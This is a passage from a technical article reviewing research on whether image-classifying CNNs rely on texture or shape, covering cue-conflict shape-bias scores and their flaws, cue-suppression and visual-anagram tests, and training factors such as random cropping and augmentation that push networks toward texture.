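The networks scored perfectly on texture because of how the researchers chose the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues did not consider the scores on silhouettes and edge drawings sufficient evidence that the networks need texture, because CNNs often do badly on any image whose statistics differ greatly from those of their training photographs. A network that relied on shape could still fail on an edge drawing because it had never been trained on thin lines against an empty background. The same objection applies to Baker's outlines and, to a lesser degree, to the glass figurines. A conflict image has natural-looking detail all over it and contains evidence for two answers, so a network's choice between them should be better evidence of whether it relies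 on texture or shape.

People followed the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue, but all four networks followed the texture more often than the shape. When shown a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 64% to "Indian elephant", and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan. The researchers found similar results for deeper, wider and more compact networks. They also found them for a network trained on Open Images, a different large collection of photographs, so networks can evidently acquire the bias without ImageNet training.

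Two further groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to go by shape answered almost exactly like the first group. Those told to ignore shape and name the texture still gave many shape answers, which Geirhos and colleagues took to mean that people find shape very hard to ignore. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that the texture group named the texture correctly only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. People had recognised 90% of the texture pictures when these were shown alone, so either the shape interfered or style transfer had made the textures hard for people to recognise. If style transfer was the cause, the figure of 95.9% overstates how strongly people prefer shape when they can see both cues clearly.

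In another version, closer to Baker's first test, the researchers cut textures into silhouettes and left the background white. The 32 people who saw these images still went by shape, while the networks' texture bias was weaker than before. In the style-transfer images, texture also covers the background, one of several faults critics have since found in the test.

### Working out the score

The last row of the table is the measure now called shape bias:

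shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A result above 50% counts as a shape bias, and one below 50% as a texture bias. Hermann and colleagues report the separate ingredients for a ResNet-50 they trained themselves. It matched the shape on 11.7% of the conflict images and the texture on 48.4%, so

shape bias = 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 11.7 / 60.1 ≈ 19.5%

The network gave about 140 shape answers and 580 texture answers on the 1,200 images. On the remaining 480 or so (39.9%), it chose one of the other 14 categories, and the formula excludes these images. The network therefore chose the texture on slightly less than half of all the images, though "a shape bias of 19.5%" can easily suggest that it did so four times out of five.

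The score soon became the standard way to compare networks. Geirhos and colleagues used it to show that training a ResNet-50 on images with swapped textures raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%.

### What the ratio can hide

The score is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how well a network recognises either cue. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers scores 80%, the same as one with 80% and 20%, though the first gives a correct shape or texture answer for only 10% of the images.

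A program that picks one of the 16 categories at random will, on average, match the shape on 6.25% of the images and the texture on another 6.25%. Its expected shape bias is therefore 50%, which is also the dividing line between texture bias and shape bias. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, tested an untrained AlexNet with random weights. Its shape bias was 46.6%, higher than that of any of the four trained networks in the original study, although it matched the shape on only 5.75% of the images.

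They propose taking the square root of the shape bias multiplied by the proportion of shape answers, which lowers the untrained network's score to √(0.466 × 0.0575) ≈ 0.164. That is an improvement, but the untrained network still scores slightly higher than Hermann's ResNet-50, which gets √(0.195 × 0.117) ≈ 0.151. Reporting the shape and texture answers separately avoids the problem.

A rising score is also ambiguous, because the network may be giving more shape answers or fewer texture answers. Hermann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one first trained to tell how far a picture had been rotated. They retrained only the final part of each network to name ImageNet classes.

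| First stage of training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming ImageNet classes | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% |
| Detecting rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% |

The shape bias rose by more than ten points, yet the network gave hardly any more shape answers. If the texture answers had stayed at 48.2%, the shape bias would have reached only 22.8%. Nearly the whole gain came from images on which the second network recognised neither cue. That network was also far less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 44.4% against 75.8%. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez found a milder form of this pattern across more than 100 trained networks. In networks with a higher shape bias, the drop in texture answers contributed at least as much to the difference as the rise in shape answers.

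The list of permitted answers also affects the score. If a network's first choice for a picture is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test can record "cat", because rabbits are not among the 16 categories. Kim and colleagues measured the effect on a range of CNNs. When the networks could use all their classes, they matched the shape on an average of 4% of the conflict images and the texture on 21%. With the restricted list, the averages rose to 20% and 30%. The formula therefore gives a shape bias of 16% with all classes and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and images.

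Versions of the same network can have different shape-bias scores. The original AlexNet and VGG-16 figures come from versions for the software package Caffe, and Geirhos and colleagues later published results for versions in another package, PyTorch. Hermann and colleagues report that AlexNet's shape bias was 42.9% in Caffe but 25.3% in PyTorch, and VGG-16's was 17.2% in Caffe but 9.2% in PyTorch. Both networks favor texture in both packages, but AlexNet looks close to an even balance only in Caffe. A difference of several points between two networks may therefore have little to do with their design.

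The choice of images can even change whether a network appears to favor shape or texture. In Baker's first test, VGG-19 gave five shape answers and four texture answers, a shape bias of 56%, while the similar VGG-16 scored only 17.2% on the style-transfer images. However, nine answers are far too few for a reliable ratio, and Baker's network had 1,000 classes to choose from.

A high shape bias also doesn't guarantee that a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this directly with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 tiles. In one order the tiles form a wolf, for example, and in another an elephant. A network gets credit only if it names both animals, which it cannot do from local evidence alone. Across 86 networks, scores on this test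 correlated with shape bias at 0.64, so the two measures share about 41% of their variation.

The formula also cannot separate texture from local shape. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that "you can think of texture as shape at a fine scale". A network that labels a surface covered in clocks as "clock" may be responding to the shape of a single intact dial, but the formula still counts the response as texture-based.

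## Do the tests show reliance on texture or on local shape?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues list several problems with cue-conflict images besides the intact clock dial that counts as texture. They also report a different kind of test, in which cues never conflict, and conclude that CNNs with ordinary ImageNet training depend mainly on local shape. If they are right, Karpathy's phrase "texture recognizers" names the wrong cue.

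### Objections to the conflict images

Style transfer copies more than texture. In an example from Burgert and colleagues, a boat given the texture of chairs also takes on their contours and colours. A network that classifies the image as a chair could be using the texture, the contours or the colours.

Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with the shape answers. They compared the networks' accuracy on each shape class in the conflict images with their accuracy on plain silhouettes and on edge drawings. Accuracy on the conflict images correlated mainly with accuracy on the edge drawings, so even a "shape" answer may owe more to local contours than to overall form. Many of the images are also hard to read. When the researchers asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each image, the participants correctly named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures.

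The texture also fills the background, which matters a lot if a network adds up evidence from the whole picture, as in the sofa example. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks on images with the texture outside the object masked. Shape-bias scores rose substantially, by about as much as they do after training on images with swapped textures. Masking didn't change the objects' shapes, so the score depends partly on how much of the picture the texture covers.

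The human results alone are open to a further objection, because participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Burgert and colleagues suspect that the silhouettes steered people towards shape when they were unsure which cue to follow.

### Preference, reliance and sensitivity

Even flawless conflict images would show only which cue dominates when shape and texture disagree, and the two rarely disagree in ordinary photographs. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) distinguishes this from how much ordinary recognition depends on either cue, which the test does not measure.

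A network's preference is the cue it follows when two cues conflict. Its reliance on a cue is how much its accuracy drops when that cue is missing. Its sensitivity to a cue is how accurately it classifies objects from that cue alone.

Measuring which cue a network prefers and measuring how much it relies on each can give very different results, and both can be correct. A network might recognise 95% of leopards in normal photographs, 90% from the coat alone and 90% from the outline alone, and always follow the coat when the two disagree. Its shape bias would be 0%, the strongest possible preference for texture. But removing either the coat or the outline would lower its accuracy by only five percentage points, so it relies on both equally.

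### Removing one cue at a time

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues collected 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories and altered every photograph in four ways. They suppressed global shape by cutting the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid of tiles, each about 75 pixels wide, and shuffling them. They suppressed local shape in the same way, but with a 6 by 6 grid of tiles about 37 pixels wide. They removed colour by converting the photograph to grayscale.

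For texture they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel p with a weighted average of the pixels q around it:

y(p) = Σ w(p, q) · x(q) / Σ w(p, q), summed over pixels q near p

w(p, q) = exp(−|p − q|² / 2a²) · exp(−|x(p) − x(q)|² / 2b²)

The constants a and b set the strength of the smoothing. The first factor in w gives distant pixels less weight, and the second does the same for pixels of a different colour. Small variations within a surface therefore average out. At a strong edge, each pixel is averaged mostly with others on its own side, so the edge stays fairly sharp.

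Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise. They then chose one of the 16 written category names or clicked "not clear". For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all ImageNet classes in each category and counted an answer as correct if the right category's total exceeded 50%.

The table shows the percentage of its original accuracy that each model kept. The modern recipe trains the same ResNet-50 design for longer and on more heavily altered photographs. ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet are later CNN designs.

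| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. People also lost the most accuracy when images were cut into small tiles, but far less than the network did. The modern training recipe closed much of the gap without changing the network's design, though EfficientNet did no better than the basic ResNet-50 despite additional training on about 300 million images.

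The test can detect heavy reliance on texture. When the researchers trained ResNet-50s on satellite and aerial photographs, the same filter caused large losses on all five collections. Many classes in these photographs, such as farmland or housing, consist almost entirely of texture.

### What a 37-pixel tile contains

The conclusion depends on calling what the small tiles destroy "local shape". BagNet-33, which classifies ImageNet photographs from separate patches 33 pixels wide, helps show what they destroy. A patch of this size fits inside a 37-pixel tile in only 5 × 5 of the 37 × 37 possible positions, so shuffling the tiles cuts through 98% of such patches. It fits inside a 75-pixel tile in 43 × 43 of 75 × 75 positions, or about a third. A network that used only evidence of this size would therefore cope much better with the large tiles than with the small ones, as the basic ResNet-50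 did.

But evidence of this size can be either shape or texture. A leopard's rosette, seen close up, may be more than 37 pixels wide, so shuffling would cut it up. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, which would make the rosettes texture, but their test would count reliance on them as reliance on local shape.

Their results for individual ImageNet classes suggest that this confusion doesn't explain everything. Shuffling small tiles hurt recognition of corn, guacamole, stone walls, spiders' webs and zebras unusually little, as one would expect if it mostly spares texture. In 88% of the 1,000 classes, however, shuffling hurt recognition more than the filter did.

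The result for large tiles is weak evidence about global shape. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy in that condition, but that doesn't show that they ignore global shape. A tile a third as wide as the picture can hold a whole head or wheel, which is often enough to choose among 16 categories.

### How much the alterations remove, and what they add

Burgert and colleagues used bilateral filtering to reduce texture, but 52% of it remained, averaged over two measures: the variation in brightness within small windows and the amount of fine detail in the whole image. Shuffling the 36 small tiles left only 18% of their measure of shape. Their main comparison is therefore uneven, because shuffling removed much more of the shape than filtering removed of the texture.

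A rough correction is to divide each loss of accuracy by the share of the cue removed, which gives 20.5 / 47.9 ≈ 0.43 for texture and 72.4 / 82.4 ≈ 0.88 for local shape. By this measure, local shape matters about twice as much as texture to the basic ResNet-50, compared with three and a half times as much before the correction. The true ratio could be quite different, because accuracy may not fall in proportion to the share removed.

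The texture measure is also crude. It depends on the amount of fine contrast, not its pattern, so an image of random noise could score as perfectly preserved texture. A filter that spares strong edges may also leave a leopard's dark rosettes visible while it smooths away the hairs between them. The researchers concede that some of what remains can look like texture, and Kim and colleagues similarly criticize the test for not fully accounting for low-level texture. A stronger Gaussian blur removes more texture, leaving 35% of the texture measure, but it reduces the shape measure to 66%, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter.

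Shuffling has the opposite defect, because it adds straight seams to the photograph. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied the seams from a shuffled picture onto the original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% with the full shuffle, so the seams could account for up to half of its loss. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% and 35%, so most of its loss came from the shuffling itself.

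The choice of photographs probably makes the networks look less dependent on texture than they are. Most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and such photographs tend to contain enough evidence for the right answer that a network can lose some of it and still succeed. In a separate analysis with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the basic ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape suppressed. Some of the extra loss must come from the finer distinctions between these classes, because recognising a dog takes less detail than recognising a Chesapeake Bay retriever, one of the classes that depended most on texture.

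The 50% threshold also affects the scores, since a network can rank the right category first with a probability of 45% and get no credit. When the researchers accepted the top-ranked category instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% of its accuracy on small tiles, while ConvNeXtV2 kept 75%, almost the same as people.

All these versions show more reliance on local shape than on texture, though how much more is uncertain. A loss of 38% on the full set of classes with half the texture still in place is too large to support the claim that texture hardly matters.

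### Visual anagrams

Suppressing a cue is a poor test of global shape, because a network may still recognize an object from its parts alone. Doshi and colleagues use visual anagrams, in which the same 16 tiles form two different animals, so a network must use the arrangement of the tiles to tell them apart.

The pairs come from a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture over many small steps, guided by a text prompt. At each step, the program calculated one change to make the picture look more like a wolf, for example, and another to make its rearranged version look more like an elephant, then combined the two. Every prompt asked for black paint on a grey background, so colour and surface don't indicate which animal is shown. The test has 72 pairs from nine animal categories.

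The configural shape score is the percentage of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly. Random guessing would score 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. Scoring each picture separately would be much less informative, because a network that was insensitive to arrangement and labeled both versions "wolf" would be right half the time, despite having a configural shape score of zero.

Many of the 86 networks tested are vision transformers, which cut the picture into small patches. A mechanism called attention lets them combine information from any two patches within a single layer, however far apart the patches are.

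| Network | Type and training | Both animals named |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | CNN limited to 33-pixel patches, ImageNet labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN, ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Vision transformer, ImageNet labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Vision transformer, images with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Vision transformer, images with captions | 77.8% |

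ResNet-50 solved 12 of the 72 pairs. The best networks came close to people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs does not explain the differences. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP ViT-B/16 classify 76.4% and 75.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. The ranking was nearly the same on a larger set of 1,440 pairs, with a correlation of 0.99.

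A network might recognise an animal from the contours that form where tiles meet, without using the whole arrangement. BagNet-33's failure on all but four pairs makes this unlikely for features up to 33 pixels wide. Somewhat larger features remain possible, because the tiles are 64 pixels wide and a ResNet-50 unit can respond to a piece of contour that runs across two or three of them. ResNet-50's score of 16.7% may therefore overstate how well it recognises the animal as a whole.

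To find out how the successful networks do it, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2-B/14. The score dropped sharply when each patch in a middle layer could attend only to neighbours at most two patches away, but hardly changed when they blocked only those neighbours. The ordinary ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches.

They also compared the networks' internal responses to pairs of pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two pictures made from the same tiles produced similar responses even if one showed a wolf and the other an elephant. By the last layers the shared tiles no longer mattered, and two wolves made from different tiles produced more similar responses than a wolf and an elephant made from the same tiles. In ResNet-50, sharing tiles made responses more similar than showing the same animal did, even at the last layer.

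How a transformer encodes position seems to matter too. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each location in the picture. Versions that encode the positions of patches relative to one another scored between 39% and 53%. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) also reports that high-scoring networks preserve the spatial layout of the patches into their deeper layers, while information from distant patches modifies what each patch represents.

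Doshi and colleagues suggest that the networks that have this ability developed it through training that links parts to wholes. DINOv2, for example, learns to produce the same output for a small crop as for a larger view of the same image. This explanation is plausible, but the networks also differ in size and training data, and the comparison doesn't separate these influences.

### Separate pictures for shape and texture

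Kim and colleagues propose replacing cue conflict with REFINED-BIAS, which measures sensitivity. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. To make the shape images, a program cut out the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make the texture images, it rearranged patches from inside the object. The 6,000 images are much clearer than the conflict images, and people named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

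A network can answer with any of its 1,000 classes, and its score depends on how high it ranks the correct one:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r(i), summed over the N images, where r(i) is the rank of the correct class for image i

A network that ranked the correct class first, second and hundredth for three images would score (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.50. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. The table lists these figures beside the same networks' shape bias on the original conflict images, measured with answers limited to the 16 categories.

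| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference | Shape bias on conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 23% | 6% |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 39% | 26% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 45% | 11% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 55% | 21% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% | 74% |

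The networks' ranking changes considerably between the two sets of images. AlexNet appears to favor shape more than VGG-16 or the basic ResNet-50 on the conflict images, but less than either on the new ones. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small pixel changes designed to cause errors, produces an even bigger reversal. The version in the table, trained against one of the strongest settings, has by far the highest shape bias on the conflict images, but it is less sensitive than the basic ResNet-50 to both shape and texture.

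The modern recipe shows the reverse pattern, leaving shape bias on the conflict images almost unchanged but raising shape sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.83. The same recipe more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 kept when Burgert and colleagues shuffled small tiles. The cue-conflict test did not show the rise in shape sensitivity because texture sensitivity rose as well, and the network's choice between the two cues barely changed.

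REFINED-BIAS tests shape and texture with images from different categories, such as hourglasses and strawberries, so comparing a score of 0.56 with one of 0.57 is partly a comparison of the categories. A shape preference of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a network relies equally on shape and texture, and differences between networks are more trustworthy than any single score. The contour drawings also contain both local and global shape, and the test doesn't show which one a network used.

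Kim and colleagues support their test by showing that it finds a stronger shape preference in networks whose training was meant to encourage the use of shape. Several of these training methods had no such effect on the suppression test from Burgert's group, and Kim's group see this as a flaw in the suppression test. Their argument assumes that the training worked as intended. That is doubtful, at least for global shape, because Doshi and colleagues found that training on swapped textures greatly raised shape bias but raised the anagram score little or not at all.

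### Where the measures agree

The measures differ on how much an ordinary ResNet-50 uses texture, but they are consistent about the size of the features it needs. It performs fairly well when the picture is divided into 75-pixel pieces and badly when the pieces are 37 pixels. It seldom tells two animals apart when only the arrangement of the tiles differs. None of the tests indicates that it uses global shape as people do. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, also attributes much of the apparent conflict in the literature to differences in method.

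"Local feature recognizer" would therefore be a safer description than "texture recognizer". The choice of term makes little difference for the leopard-print sofa, because its rosettes are local features whether we call them texture or shape.

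## Why training favours texture

Karpathy blamed the training data for the misclassification of the leopard-print sofa, and Khurshudov blamed the small filters as well. Later researchers have examined five possible causes. Many ImageNet classes may differ mainly in surface detail, so texture helps predict the labels. Training routinely uses random crops of photographs, which may remove outlines but leave surfaces intact. The objective, which is the quantity that training minimises, may also matter. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, may favour whichever cue is easiest to extract. The architecture, with its small filters and pooling, may also be a cause.

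These causes can combine, as when an architecture makes texture easy to extract and the training photographs make it useful. Most of the experiments below measure shape bias on style-transfer images, so what counts as texture in them includes some local shape.

### Two equally reliable cues

A small example shows how training can favour texture even if shape is just as reliable. Suppose that a classifier must separate leopards (y = +1) from sofas (y = −1) using one measurement of texture and one of shape. Both always indicate the correct class, but the texture signal is three times as strong:

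x(texture) = 3y, x(shape) = y

The classifier multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results. A positive total f means leopard:

f = w(texture) · x(texture) + w(shape) · x(shape)

Training lowers the loss log(1 + exp(−y · f)), which is the usual one for two classes. Each step of gradient descent then changes the weights by

Δw(texture) = η · g · 3 and Δw(shape) = η · g · 1, where g = 1 / (1 + exp(y · f))

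Here η is the step size and g is the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong class. Every step adds three times as much to the texture weight as to the shape weight, so if both weights start at zero, they are always 3a and a for some number a. Texture then contributes 3a × 3 = 9a to the total and shape contributes a × 1 = a. The ratio is 9:1 because a signal's strength affects both how fast its weight grows and the value that the weight multiplies.

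For a leopard-print sofa, the total is 9a − a = 8a. This is positive at every stage of training, so the model always classifies the sofa as a leopard. If training stops when the model assigns the correct class a probability of 99% on ordinary pictures, a is about 0.46, and the model assigns "leopard" a probability of 97.5% for the leopard-print sofa.

Yet this classifier favours texture even though it doesn't need it. Using shape alone, it still assigns the correct class a probability of 61%, so removing texture would not cause any errors.

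Texture also slows the learning of shape. As the texture weight grows, g falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and both weights almost stop changing. Without texture, the shape weight would have to reach 4.6, ten times its value here, before the classifier reached 99% confidence. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same effect in a network with 500 hidden units. When a slight shift of the training points made it possible to separate two classes by horizontal position alone, the network no longer used vertical position.

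### Predictive cues and available cues

The example assumes that texture is the stronger signal, but no single number measures signal strength in real photographs. Research on shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that works in training but fails elsewhere, offers a more general account. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a cue indicates the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (its availability).

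They generated artificial data with two cues and varied both properties. When the cues were equally reliable, networks favoured the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured it even if it was less reliable, and deeper networks did so more strongly. For a simplified network with one hidden layer, the researchers derived a rule for which cue has more influence. It is the one with the larger product

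a · μ

where a is the cue's availability and μ increases with its predictivity. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 70% of the time has a μ of 0.52. A texture that is right 70% of the time but three times as available scores 1.57, so it outweighs a shape that is right 90% of the time. The derivation assumes a very wide network and little variation within each class, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

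The two-cue example is limited as evidence because it uses a linear classifier, and they found that linear models were almost unbiased when both cues were noisy. The cues sometimes disagree in such data, and training can use these cases to correct the weights.

That correction can fail if a model can memorise the exceptions. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each with a cue that was always right, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time but ten times as strong, and 298 measurements of pure noise. The model classified all the training examples correctly, but fewer than 40% of new examples in which the shortcut was usually wrong. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and chance patterns in the noise for the rest. A CNN with millions of weights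 could likewise memorise a few leopard-print sofas individually without learning to rely more on shape.

Puli and colleagues traced the problem to the loss, which keeps pushing the model to become more certain, and reduced it with losses that discourage excessive certainty. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that a preference for the shortcut can survive this change, so the loss is not the only reason for it. They point to the speed of learning. In a very wide network, the error that remains for a given pattern after training for a time t is

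error(t) = error(0) · exp(−ηλt)

In their linear model, λ is larger for patterns that more training examples share. If λ were three times as large for texture as for shape, the shape error would still be at 10% of its starting value when the texture error had fallen to 0.1% of its own.

How available a cue is depends partly on how many pixels it covers. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network relied more on the larger object, even when that object's colour was the less reliable cue. A leopard's coat covers far more pixels than its outline. Consistent with this, *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that all the networks it tested favoured shape once the texture was removed from the background of the style-transfer images.

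Texture isn't always the more available cue. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with shape and texture predicting the label equally well. After training, a linear classifier could read shape from the networks' upper layers much more accurately than texture. The same was true of untrained networks with random weights, so training mostly strengthened the cue that was already easier to read. The study didn't test which cue the networks would follow when shape and texture conflicted, but its results make it hard to argue that every CNN learns texture first whatever the images contain.

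### Learning shape when the labels require it

If CNNs could not learn shape, or learned it only with great difficulty, changing the training data would not help much. Hermann and colleagues tested whether CNNs have this difficulty using Navon figures, which are large letters built from many copies of a small letter, such as an H made of small S's. The large letter is the shape and the small letters are the texture. Because both come from the same alphabet, recognising shape and recognising texture are more comparable tasks than they would be with outlines and fur.

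They made 3,250 of these figures and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small one. Both networks learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less training and fewer examples to do so. The researchers concluded that texture bias comes from training on ImageNet rather than being built into CNNs.

This experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The small letter gave no information about the large one, so a network trained to identify the large letter had to use shape. The experiment shows that a network can learn to use shape, but it could still prefer texture when both cues work, as they do in most photographs.

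### Labels that depend on fine detail

About 120 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are dog breeds. Many breeds have similar outlines, so a network that tells them apart must use the coat or small details of the face. Hermann and colleagues suggest that classes like these may drive texture bias.

A network that covers larger areas at the expense of fine detail should then do worse on dogs. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared an ordinary CNN with a version whose 3 by 3 filters had gaps between their weights. Each filter read nine pixels spread over a 7 by 7 square, a change that earlier work had found to increase shape bias. After retraining only the last layer on small sets of images, they obtained these accuracies:

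| Images | Ordinary filters | Filters with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 45.0% |

The loss of 26.5 points on dogs is much larger than the gains on sketches and silhouettes. However, the second network recognised pure textures as well as the first, so it may have done worse on dogs more because it missed small shapes, such as an ear or muzzle, than because it missed texture. In either case, training a network to name dog breeds strongly favours the use of local detail. The comparison is also evidence that architecture matters, because both networks were trained on ImageNet.

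Networks also learn unintended associations between textures and objects. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, describe an earlier study in which two of them showed networks pictures of plain textures and recorded the networks' object labels. Some labels were predictable, such as "waffle iron" for a waffled surface, but others were not, such as "shower curtain" for polka dots. Shower curtains can have any pattern, so this association probably reflects the particular curtains in the training photographs.

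For their newer study they used synthetic pictures of 56 textures, and scored the link between texture i and object class j as

TAV(i, j) = P(j | i) · [1 − H(i)] · P(i | j) · [1 − H(j)]

P(j | i) is the share of pictures of texture i that the network labels j, and P(i | j) is the share of pictures labelled j that show texture i. H(i) increases as the labels for texture i spread over more classes, and H(j) increases as label j covers more textures. So the score is high only if the network labels texture i as j almost every time and rarely gives that label to other textures. The network gave an object label with a probability above 96% to more than 25,000 of the texture pictures, none of which showed an object.

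Hoak and colleagues then applied this to real photographs. Within some classes, the network's accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the class's usual texture and those with other textures. In a collection of natural photographs that networks confidently misclassify, they found that over 90% had a texture unusual for their true class.

These two results are weaker than they look. To decide which texture a photograph contained, the researchers compared the network's class probabilities for the photograph with its usual answers for each texture. If the network mistook a snake for a honeycomb, this method would tend to find a honeycomb texture in the photograph for that reason alone. When ten people judged the textures in a sample of photographs, they agreed with the method over 90% of the time for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed", less than the 25% expected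 from guessing among the four options. The associations measured on plain textures don't have this problem.

### Cropping

Ordinary training rarely gives a network a whole photograph. The training program cuts out a random piece covering 8% to 100% of the area and resizes it to a standard size. The smallest square piece of a square photograph is 28% as wide as the original. A piece of that size from a picture of a leopard may contain plenty of rosettes but no recognisable outline, and it is still labelled "leopard".

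Hermann and colleagues compared this with training on a fixed crop from the centre:

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

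Centre crops raised the shape bias of all four networks. In ResNet-50, the share of images classified by shape rose from 11.7% to 16.3%, and the share classified by texture fell from 48.4% to 41.1%. But the networks still favoured texture by a wide margin, so random cropping is only part of the cause of texture bias. The networks also became less accurate, probably because a fixed crop gives them less varied pictures to learn from.

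### Making texture less reliable

In another set of experiments, the researchers altered the colours of half the training photographs, blurred them or added noise. These changes disturb surface detail more than large forms, so they make texture a less dependable cue. The researchers also wanted to imitate the varied conditions in which people see things, since most photographs in large collections are well lit.

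For a ResNet-50 with random crops, noise alone raised the shape bias from 19.5% to 30.7%, colour distortion to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Turning the photographs by 90, 180 or 270 degrees had no effect. Varied training pictures are therefore not enough by themselves, and the type of variation matters. The effects also added up when the researchers combined the changes. Each row of this table includes all the changes above it:

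| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
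| Training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network favours shape, although it has the same architecture and labels as the first. Shape answers more than tripled, while the share of images on which the network recognised neither cue barely changed, from 39.9% to 38.4%, so the rise is not an artefact of the ratio.

However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points, mostly after the restriction to larger crops. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes rose from 22.4% to 29.8% with the first three changes. The remaining changes added 26 points to the shape bias but raised accuracy on sketches only to 30.5%, so the later gains in shape bias evidently did little to help recognise objects without their usual surfaces.

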